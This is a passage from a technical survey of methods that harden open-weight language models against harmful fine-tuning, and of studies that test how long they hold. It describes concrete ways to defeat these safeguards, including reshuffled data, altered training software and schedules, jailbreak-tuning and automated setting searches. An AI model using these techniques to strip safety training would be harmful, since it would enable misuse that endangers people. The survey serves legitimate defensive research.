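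The patch can be very small for models trained to reason at length. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* applied adapters to three such models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Rank-1 adapters on the feedforward blocks made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their scores in mathematics, science and programming close to the original. On the 14B model, adapting one of the three matrices in each block was enough, and limiting the adapter to 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well. The tests used direct harmful requests and no jailbreaks.

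A theoretical analysis in the same paper suggests why a small rank helps. For a simplified linear model, it shows that the loss on the original task after LoRA training is at most about

C · (r − r_new) / D

where *r* is the adapter's rank and r_new the rank that the new task requires. C is a constant, and D measures how many directions the original ability is spread over. Unneeded rank therefore does less damage to an ability that uses many directions. The researchers expect reasoning to be such an ability and refusing to need very few directions.

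They predicted that LoRA would work less well for models that only follow instructions, and a test on Qwen2 1.5B supported this, as LoRA gave no good balance between safety and usefulness. But LoRA worked well on the models in the table above, which are also ordinary instruction-following models. Those models are about five times as large and were tested differently, so size may matter more than the kind of ability, though nobody has yet varied size and kind of ability separately.

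Both groups started from models that nobody had trained on harmful answers. A hosting provider would also need the patch to work after training on a customer's data had made the model comply with harmful requests, and without making the model refuse the customer's legitimate ones. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge would reveal little about such refusals.

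## Hardening a model before its weights are released

Data filters, restricted adapters and repairs work only if whoever controls the fine-tuning wants the model to stay safe. With open weights, that person may be the attacker, so any protection has to be in the weights at release. Zloczower and colleagues add that the developer can't protect the model by training for longer, because the attacker trains afterwards and chooses how long to continue.

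Hardening also suits hosted services. *Antibody* (2026) points out that a provider hardens a model once, before any customer fine-tunes it, whereas most other defences add work to every fine-tuning job.

### Two aims and four loss templates

An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still capable, so a defence can aim to prevent either outcome. Zloczower and colleagues sort the fifteen hardening methods in their review by aim. Anchoring is meant to keep harmful training ineffective. Self-destruction lets the model learn harmful answers but is meant to make that training ruin its general abilities.

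They also reduce the methods' training objectives to four templates. Let L_s be the loss on refusals of harmful requests, L_c the loss on ordinary tasks and L_h the loss on harmful answers. A developer who did no hardening would minimise L_align = L_s + L_c.

| Template | What the developer minimises | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robust region | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λ L_c(θ) | Anchoring |
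| 2. Removal of harmful information | L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ) | Anchoring |
| 3. Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack | Either |
| 4. Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Self-destruction |

In template 1, δ is a change to the weights or activations, and Δ limits its size. R_purge is low when the model's activations on harmful text carry little usable information. R penalises the outcome the developer wants to prevent after an attack, which may be a harmful model or a capable one. L_couple is low when learning harmful answers makes the model's ordinary answers worse.

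The templates simplify somewhat. Vaccine and Booster, for example, train on refusals and have no separate term for ordinary tasks.

### Vaccine: refusals that survive a shift in activations

To make refusals survive the embedding drift that harmful fine-tuning causes, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, train the model to refuse while something disturbs its activations. They add a change ε_l to the output of each layer *l* and solve

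min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of the average loss on (xᵢ, yᵢ)

where *w* denotes the weights, each xᵢ is a harmful request and yᵢ a safe answer. The inner maximum is the worst disturbance of total size ρ, and the weights have to produce refusals in spite of it. Finding the exact maximum would be expensive, so Vaccine treats the loss as a straight line near the current activations, which gives

ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖

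Here g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer *l*. For a model with two layers whose gradients are 3 and 4, a ρ of 2 gives changes of 1.2 and 1.6. Each training step takes one pass to find the disturbance and another to train against it. On Llama 2 7B, this raised the time per step from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds but added only 0.12 GB of memory.

Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine on 1,000 customer examples, mostly film reviews. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the harmfulness score was 42.8% with Vaccine and 52.6% with ordinary safety training. Accuracy on the reviews was slightly lower with Vaccine, at 93.0% compared with 94.8%. When 20% were harmful, the harmfulness scores were 56.6% with Vaccine and 60.0% with ordinary safety training. The hardened model already had a high harmfulness score, 43.8%, before it was trained on any customer data.

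A larger ρ gives more protection but makes the model less useful. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmfulness score from 54.4% to 44.2% and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. The direction of the disturbance also matters. With random noise instead, one setting gave a harmfulness score of 56.0% and accuracy of only 73.8%.

### RepNoise: harmful representations pushed towards noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, wanted to meet the four conditions for a successful defence that they had set out earlier that year. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

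loss = ℓ_stability − β ℓ_ascent + α ℓ_noise

The first term is the loss on harmless examples. ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers, which the minus sign pushes up. ℓ_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise:

ℓ_noise = KL( p(Z | X) ‖ N(0, I) )

where X is the harmful text, Z the activations it produces and N(0, I) a standard bell-shaped distribution. If Z has the same distribution whatever the text, it carries no information about the text, and later layers can't use it to build an answer. RepNoise estimates the distance separately for each layer, with a measure that compares samples from the two distributions.

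The noise term is there because raising the loss on harmful answers mostly changes the last layers. The earlier layers still represent the harmful content, so an attacker can restore the answers quickly. Rosati and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning hardened versions of Llama 2 7B on harmful questions and answers. A classifier rated the harmfulness of the resulting models' answers from 0 to 1.

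| | Before attack | 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Extra safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 1) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The noise term provided nearly all the protection against the stronger attack. The defence also depended on changing the lowest layers. When the researchers froze those layers during hardening, even the weaker attack raised harmfulness to 0.73.

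Hardening had little effect on the model's usefulness. Scores on seven benchmarks changed by at most two percentage points, and the hardened model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did. But harmless training could weaken the protection. After the model had learned one of these tasks, the weaker attack raised its harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training.

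RepNoise also protected against five kinds of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of the hardening data, such as violence and privacy violations. The examples of these harms came from the same dataset as the hardening data, BeaverTails. Fine-tuning on harmful questions from a different dataset could break the defence, and hardening against harmful questions didn't stop a model from learning to write toxic text. The researchers also report that higher learning rates and more data can defeat RepNoise.

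### Booster: less progress from a harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate the attack during safety training. If *f* is the loss on refusals and *h* the loss on harmful answers, Booster minimises

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖) ]

The bracket is how much one harmful training step of length α would lower the harmful loss. For a small α, this is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster favours weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat, even if that loss is low. In the researchers' measurements, the hardened model began with a lower harmful loss than an ordinary one, but its loss fell more slowly during the attack.

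An exact gradient of the bracket would need second derivatives. Booster leaves them out and uses

∇f(w) + λ [ ∇h(w) − ∇h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖) ]

which takes three passes per step. The main comparison used Llama 2 7B and 1,000 customer examples, again mostly film reviews.

| Safety training | Harmfulness, 10% harmful data | Harmfulness, 20% harmful data | Accuracy, 10% harmful data | Training time | Memory |
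|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.7% | 61.7% | 93.1% | 0.54 hours | 49 GB |
| RepNoise | 32.1% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 2.69 hours | 72 GB |
| Vaccine | 28.3% | 55.2% | 93.7% | 1.06 hours | 51 GB |
| Booster | 8.3% | 25.5% | 93.2% | 1.86 hours | 58 GB |

RepNoise barely helped in Huang and colleagues' tests, although its developers had reported almost complete protection. The developers had hardened a finished chat model, while Huang and colleagues did the safety training themselves with LoRA adapters, so the result seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

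Booster's advantage also varied. With 2,500 customer examples, 10% of them harmful, its harmfulness score rose to 50.9%, compared with 75.3% for ordinary safety training. On a general conversation task, it lowered the score only from 40.7% to 36.7%. Booster is also sensitive to its settings. Increasing α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the score from 8.3% to 72.4%, more than twice as high as with ordinary safety training. Booster needs little harmful data, as fifty examples gave a score of 5.1%, though twenty gave 54.0%.

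### TAR: looking many steps ahead

A model can resist one harmful step and give way after a hundred. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate attacks of 64 steps. Their method, TAR, minimises

λ_TR · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

L_TR measures how far an attack has succeeded. L_retain combines the loss on ordinary text with a penalty for changing the activations on that text. Tracing exactly how 64 steps of training depend on the starting weights would take too much memory and computation. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had shifted them by a fixed amount.

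To protect knowledge of weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues use an L_TR that trains the attacked model to have high entropy, which means spreading its predictions evenly over all possible tokens. They had first tried a version of the negative of the attacker's loss, which Henderson and colleagues had used in 2022, but the model learned to make the attacker's loss jump in the first few steps, after which it quickly fell again. With the entropy objective, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

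TAR also needs an initial safeguard, which maps the activations on hazardous text to random vectors. This safeguard resembles RepNoise and gave little protection on its own. After fine-tuning attacks, a model with only this safeguard answered 61.6% of biosecurity questions correctly on average, compared with 35.2% for a model also trained against the simulated attacks.

Hardened versions of Llama 3 8B were tested with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

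| Hazardous subject | Original model | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The best rival method averaged 61.3% accuracy on biosecurity after the attacks. An average can be misleading, however, because an attacker needs only one attack that works, and TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates. Once Tamirisa and colleagues knew that TAR was weak against attacks that train on harmless data before hazardous data, they added such attacks to the simulation, and accuracy after them fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. After they fixed a fault in how their software shuffled data, the resistance was consistent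 for 500 steps but inconsistent by step 1,000.

General knowledge scores fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, a large loss for a developer whose model has to compete with others. A weaker setting of λ_TR kept the score at 62.5% in the biosecurity test, but post-attack accuracy on the hazardous questions rose to 39.9%.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time on the hardened model, compared with 72.5% on the original. The hardening itself also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

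Zloczower and colleagues class TAR as anchoring, but it can also act as self-destruction. When an attack failed to restore hazardous knowledge, the model's general knowledge was also poor afterwards. This could hurt well-meaning users whose data accidentally includes some of the protected material. But when the model was fine-tuned on clean economics texts, it got better at economics and its hazardous knowledge stayed low.

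Training used eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. TAR training against weapons knowledge ran for 750 rounds, and the simulated attacks alone took 48,000 training steps. Tamirisa and colleagues expect larger models to need a more efficient version of TAR.

### SEAM: harmful training that damages the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, make the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers point in opposite directions. Let g_a be the gradient on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. A harmful training step with learning rate η changes the ordinary loss by about

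−η g_a · g_b = −η ‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_a, g_b)

If the gradients have lengths 2 and 1, their cosine is −0.5 and η is 0.1, the step raises the ordinary loss by 0.1. Their method, SEAM, trains the model to make the cosine as negative as possible:

loss = L_ul + α L_up + β cos(g_a, g_b)

L_ul raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. L_up, the loss on refusals, keeps the model stable during hardening. Differentiating the cosine would again require second derivatives, so SEAM estimates them by measuring how each gradient changes after a tiny shift in the weights. Hardening takes only 500 steps, though each step requires computing several gradients.

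Before any attack, hardening lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on four general benchmarks from 51.6% to 50.8%. The hardened model learned ordinary tasks about as well as the original, scoring 94.4% on film reviews, compared with 94.0% for the original, and 17.3% on school mathematics, compared with 18.8%.

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues hardened the model against seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the other seven categories in the same collection. The table gives the harmfulness score, followed by the benchmark average.

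| Attacker's learning rate | Original model | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% / 51.6% | 3.8% / 50.9% |
| 0.00002 | 27.1% / 51.9% | 11.7% / 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% / 50.2% | 1.5% / 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% / 49.1% | 0.0% / 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% / 48.8% | 0.0% / 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% / 48.9% | 0.0% / 26.6% |

At high learning rates, the attacker got a model that scored close to chance on the benchmarks. The weakest attack was the most successful. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its benchmark average stays above 30%. The model in the second row meets both conditions, though its harmfulness is only just above 10%.

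Wang and colleagues report that a model that has collapsed under SEAM is extremely hard to restore. This matters little when the weights are open, because an attacker can start again from the released file and lose only the cost of a training run. Self-destruction therefore deters attackers only if every affordable attack fails, including those designed to preserve the model's general abilities. SEAM withstood one such attack, which added a term for ordinary tasks to the training objective, but Wang and colleagues leave more specialised attacks to later work.

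SEAM may cause few problems for a well-meaning user whose dataset contains some harmful examples. When 20% of an otherwise ordinary dataset was harmful, the SEAM model had a harmfulness score of 9.5% and kept its benchmark average at 50.8%, while the original model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6%.

### Variants of these methods

Most other hardening methods change one part of these designs. The table follows Zloczower and colleagues' descriptions. They assign AntiDote to template 1 in their overview but discuss it under template 3. Antibody has elements of both templates. AntiDote is unrelated to Antidote, the pruning method for finished models.

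| Method | Template | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| T-Vaccine | 1 | Disturbs activations only in layers with large harmful gradients |
| VAA | 1 | Disturbs the weights and trains more on the groups of safety examples the model handles worst |
| LoX | 1 | Strengthens the main directions of the weight change from safety training, without further training |
| AntiDote | 1 or 3 | Trains the model against LoRA adapters generated to attack it |
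| Antibody | 1 or 3 | Limits progress from a simulated harmful step and trains the resulting model to refuse |
| CTRAP | 3 | Trains the model to repeat a fixed error token on ordinary prompts after a simulated harmful step |
| SDD | 4 | Trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this damages its ability to follow instructions |

LoX takes the least compute because it only edits the finished weights. T-Vaccine also aims to save resources. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) says that Vaccine needs a lot of memory because it stores activations, gradients and perturbations for every layer. But Vaccine's developers found that it used only 0.12 GB more memory than ordinary safety training, so most of any large saving must come from data that ordinary training also stores.

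Methods from different templates can also work together. Huang and colleagues added Vaccine to Booster, which reduced the average harmfulness score from 45.1% to 41.2% but also slightly reduced accuracy. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) investigates a similar combination of one defence that acts on activations and another that acts on weights.

All these methods prepare a model for a limited attack, such as a disturbance of a certain size or 64 steps of training. The results above come mostly from the methods' developers, and independent tests with longer or different attacks have been much less favourable.

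### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Instead of hardening a model, developers can filter dangerous material out of its pre-training data, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as a key intervention. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text on dangerous biology and some without it.

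Their filter has two stages. The first searches for listed keywords and lets through any document with fewer than two matches, which was about 92% of the pre-training data. In the second, a small language model trained on documents labelled by experts classifies the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training the main model and took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the keywords had flagged, 8.4% of the pre-training documents.

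The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks. On biosecurity questions asked without a list of choices, they scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as models hardened after pre-training could withstand. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs.

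The comparison included circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters to scramble a model's activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid it but had no effect on the filtered models' biosecurity scores. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it takes a lot of computation and had side effects in earlier tests. TAR's own results are hard to compare with theirs because the models started with different amounts of knowledge. Llama 3 8B answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions before hardening, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%, so they had less knowledge to keep out.

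Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering alone can't do. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biology to the training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

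Later work suggests that a developer can do more than filter the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also suppress the unwanted knowledge during pre-training, by alternating ordinary training steps with steps that raise the loss on it. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To match the unfiltered model's loss, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text with a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way as with one trained only on filtered data. Stronger suppression made the model worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as models got larger.

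It is less clear why filtered models learn slowly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The attention mechanism multiplies one set of weights, the queries, by another, the keys. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged but alters how the model responds to further training. The researchers used a rewriting of this general kind to make the unfiltered model recover more slowly than the strictly filtered one, without changing its outputs or knowledge. Slow learning therefore doesn't prove that information is missing. The result applies to the attacks they tested, and an attacker who noticed the rewriting could probably reverse it.

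Developers of biological AI models already depend on filtering pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral proteins. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes restored some of the abilities that filtering was meant to remove, but nobody could tell how much the filtering had achieved because there was no unfiltered version for comparison. Among language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in the larger models.

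Developers have to filter training data before the most expensive part of training, so they can't add this defence to a finished model. Tse and colleagues regard filtering as one of the most durable defences available, but point out that researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which abilities. Filtering also doesn't make refusals harder to remove, so open-weight developers still depend on methods such as RepNoise and SEAM to guard against fraud or harassment.

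## How long hardened models hold out

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the published attacks on RepNoise and TAR with small changes, and both defences failed. They chose these two methods because their developers had said clearly which attacks each should withstand. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to a safe's rating, which may certify only that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. They kept most of their attacks within the limits the developers had set.

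### Reruns of RepNoise and TAR

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise using the released model and the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times. The original code presented the examples in the same order every time, so it always gave the same result. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the hardened model almost as harmful as the original Llama 2 7B after the same attack. The developers' published scores were genuine and fell within the range of the new runs, but an attacker could get a different result by reshuffling the examples and trying again.

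The hardened TAR model scored about 25% on multiple-choice biosecurity questions, no better than guessing. According to the original paper, two of three attacks had no effect and the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, all three raised the score above 60% at least once, not far below Llama 3 8B's score before hardening.

A defence that fails only occasionally is weak when attempts are cheap. If an attack works in one attempt out of five, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts works is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten.

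The choice of training software also mattered. The developers of RepNoise and TAR had written their own training programs for the attacks. With the same settings in a widely used Hugging Face program, the attacks became more reliable, and the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the unprotected one. A small change in how the learning rate varied during training was enough to overcome TAR. Training a TAR model tends to begin with extremely large gradients, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these ruin the model in the first few steps. Attacks that avoided this early instability consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge.

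TAR's known weakness against LoRA hardly affected its published average. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, the average covered 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of fine-tuning on a single dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both succeeded.

Neither RepNoise nor TAR removed the information it was meant to remove. An early release of the TAR model scored 25%, the level of chance, when the software compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. It scored above 45%, without any fine-tuning, when researchers put the questions in its usual chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read its written answers. A revised release no longer had this problem but was overly cautious about harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning on unrelated data also brought the information back. Training on a hundred harmless examples restored most of the RepNoise model's harmful answers, and the TAR model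 largely recovered after training on text that its developers had used to preserve ordinary knowledge.

Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that their models resisted fine-tuning for up to 5,000 steps, but they lowered the figure to 500 in the revised version of their paper.

### Searching for the strongest attack

Repeating a known attack five times is still a mild test, because an attacker can also look for better settings. Hossain and colleagues automated that search in TamperBench. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had released. They tampered with each model in nine ways:

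- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless data
- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful data
- fine-tuning on harmful data in other languages
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak or a trigger
- an attack that alters the model's internal activations while it runs

Hossain and colleagues used a program to try 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. They then chose the combination with the highest harmfulness score on StrongREJECT among those that lowered the model's result on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search can select settings that badly damage the model's general abilities. When they maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

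Even with the cap, every model's worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 on the 0-to-1 scale. Harmfulness averaged 0.81 across the models after LoRA on harmful data and 0.82 after full fine-tuning, so an attacker loses little effectiveness by using LoRA, which needs less computing power. One form of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 and was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 over all the malicious attacks, whether or not they had received ordinary safety training.

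The released hardened models did little better. CRL, a method that scrambles activations on harmful text, had a worst case of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected Llama 3 8B. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the largest improvement. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

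Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on the safety-trained Llama 3 8B and on Qwen3 8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the two Llama models' accuracy on the knowledge test from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

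A smaller test applied LoRA to larger models without added defences. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81. Size alone evidently offers no protection beyond making training more expensive.

These scores are somewhat uncertain because an automatic judge rated the answers, and picking the best of 40 noisy results slightly overstates harmfulness. The knowledge test had only 560 questions, so some of the selected models may have lost more than a tenth of their ability. Neither problem is large enough to explain why hardened and unhardened models scored so similarly. The benchmark tests only defences that protect refusals, so it doesn't cover models trained on filtered data.

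Hossain and colleagues cite *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which found a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best result in other researchers' tests was several hundred.

### Training for longer

TamperBench varies many settings at once, whereas Zloczower and colleagues mainly varied the length of the attack. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning) to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B. They then trained each hardened model with LoRA on harmful data at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. They measured harmfulness and general ability 21 times in each run, and attacked the unprotected models in the same way for comparison.

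All 72 models were more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, at about the same point as in the unprotected model. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six hardened models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one ended at 0.528.

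The count of 72 out of 72 includes increases of very different sizes, such as 0.022 and 0.520. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. General ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness during the attack | General ability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 45.1% to 53.7% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 57.4% to 50.1% |
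| VAA, Qwen3 8B | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 45.5% to 25.5% |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | never above 0.069 | 42.5% to 37.8% |

The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, making the model both harmful and more capable. CTRAP was meant to ruin the model if it was trained on harmful data, but the model's test score fell by only seven points. VAA was not designed to ruin models, but it came closer to doing so on Qwen3. The attacker was left with a nearly useless model that scored close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

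Zephyr hardened with VAA is the one clear exception, holding out at all three learning rates. But hardening cut its score from 66.4% to 42.5%, so it lost more than half of its margin over random guessing before anyone attacked it. VAA did not protect the other three models in this way, and nobody has explained why Zephyr differed.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting once, with a single harmful dataset, and extended the attack by repeating the same examples rather than adding new ones. They tested none of the methods that remove harmful information, such as RepNoise. They measured ability on 600 questions that they had also used to choose settings for some of the defences. VAA on Zephyr might still fail under training longer than their longest attack.

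One rule, borrowed from older research on attacks against machine learning systems, is that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. The cost of LoRA fine-tuning supports this. If a run on an 8-billion-parameter model costs $1.50 to $6, a defence that forces the attacker to train ten times as long adds at most about $54.

Developers of new defences have responded by simulating longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method called PATCHER. It runs a simulated attack of several hundred steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

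loss = a L(θ + δ) + (1 − a) L(θ)

L is the loss on safe answers, θ the current weights, and *a* sets the balance between the two goals. TAR simulates a new attack for every update of the model, whereas PATCHER reuses each δ for up to 1,000 updates. Hardening took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when the simulated attack and the hardening ran in parallel.

The researchers tested PATCHER on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using full fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the attacked model answered, averaged over five runs. The developers hardened the model against examples from BeaverTails, so the last two columns give results for unfamiliar data.

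| Defence | Attack with BeaverTails | Attack with PKU-SafeRLHF | Attack with Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

TAR and Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training in every column. PATCHER gave real protection against the familiar data but hardly any against Toxic-DPO, and it became less effective as the attacker's dataset grew. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but further increases helped less, probably because the simulated and actual attacks used different data and diverged. Longer simulations therefore don't solve the basic problem that the developer has to guess what the attacker will do.

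### Slowing training by raising curvature

A defence that slowed every kind of training would not need such guesses. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out the limits of this approach. They start from the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its loss is

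½(L a² + b²)

where L is the curvature in the direction of *a*. Training at a learning rate η multiplies *a* by (1 − ηL) and *b* by (1 − η) at each step. If η is larger than 2/L, the first factor is below −1, so *a* swings back and forth with growing size and training breaks down. When L is 1, a learning rate of 0.5 halves both weights at every step. When L is 10,000, the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002, and it then takes about 3,500 steps to halve *b*. One steep direction is enough to slow progress in all the others.

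The best possible method that uses only gradients obeys the same principle. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps it needs is about

√(2 L D² / ε) − 1

where L is the largest curvature, D the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and ε the error that the user will accept. Raising the curvature a hundredfold makes training take ten times as many steps. A defender could in principle increase D instead, but a pre-trained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks. Trapping the attacker's training in a bad solution is not promising either, because such traps are rare in large networks and very hard to find.

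Rosati and colleagues therefore raise the curvature, with a method called SpecDef. It writes a weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ lists how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of these stretching factors by a number such as 10,000, which turns Σ into a new matrix Σ̃. It then adds an extra layer that reverses the change:

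(U Σ Σ̃⁻¹ Uᵀ)(U Σ̃ Vᵀ) = U Σ Vᵀ

Together, the two layers produce the same output as the original matrix. If the matrix were a single number, for example, SpecDef would replace a weight of 2 with a weight of 20,000 followed by a weight of 0.0001. The output is still twice the input, but raising the second weight by 0.0001 now doubles it. A training step of ordinary size therefore ruins the model, and a step small enough to be safe may be lost to rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

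SpecDef takes seconds to apply, even to a 20-billion-parameter model, and changed benchmark scores by at most about one percentage point. In the main test, Rosati and colleagues measured how many training steps a model with suppressed biosecurity knowledge needed to reach 60% on a test of that knowledge. At the learning rate that worked best for the attacker overall, unprotected Llama 3.1 8B needed about 10 steps. Models protected with one of nine earlier methods, including RepNoise and TAR, needed between 20 and 66. The strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* lasted longest, at 126 steps. That is far short of the 10,000 steps in its developers' own experiments, but the two studies trained and scored the models differently.

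With SpecDef and a multiplier of 10,000, training broke down within about ten steps at every learning rate, and the model never reached 60%. Optimisers that estimate the curvature and adapt to it also failed once the multiplier was large enough. Small multipliers can speed up the attack because they make the gradients larger. In a test of refusals at the lowest learning rate, the attack took 293 steps on unprotected Llama 3.1. With a multiplier of 1,000, the runs lasted 33 steps on average before they succeeded or broke down, and their average harmfulness was 0.67. A multiplier of one million stopped the attack in every run.

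### Why an informed opponent can restore the speed

Rosati and colleagues then prove that their own approach cannot provide security. Under common assumptions about the data and the model's nonlinear functions, a defender who wants to raise the curvature without limit has to do it through the weight matrices. An opponent can undo such a change by spreading it over more layers. If M is the largest stretching factor in a network with *n* layers, adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers is enough to reduce it to

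M^(1/k)

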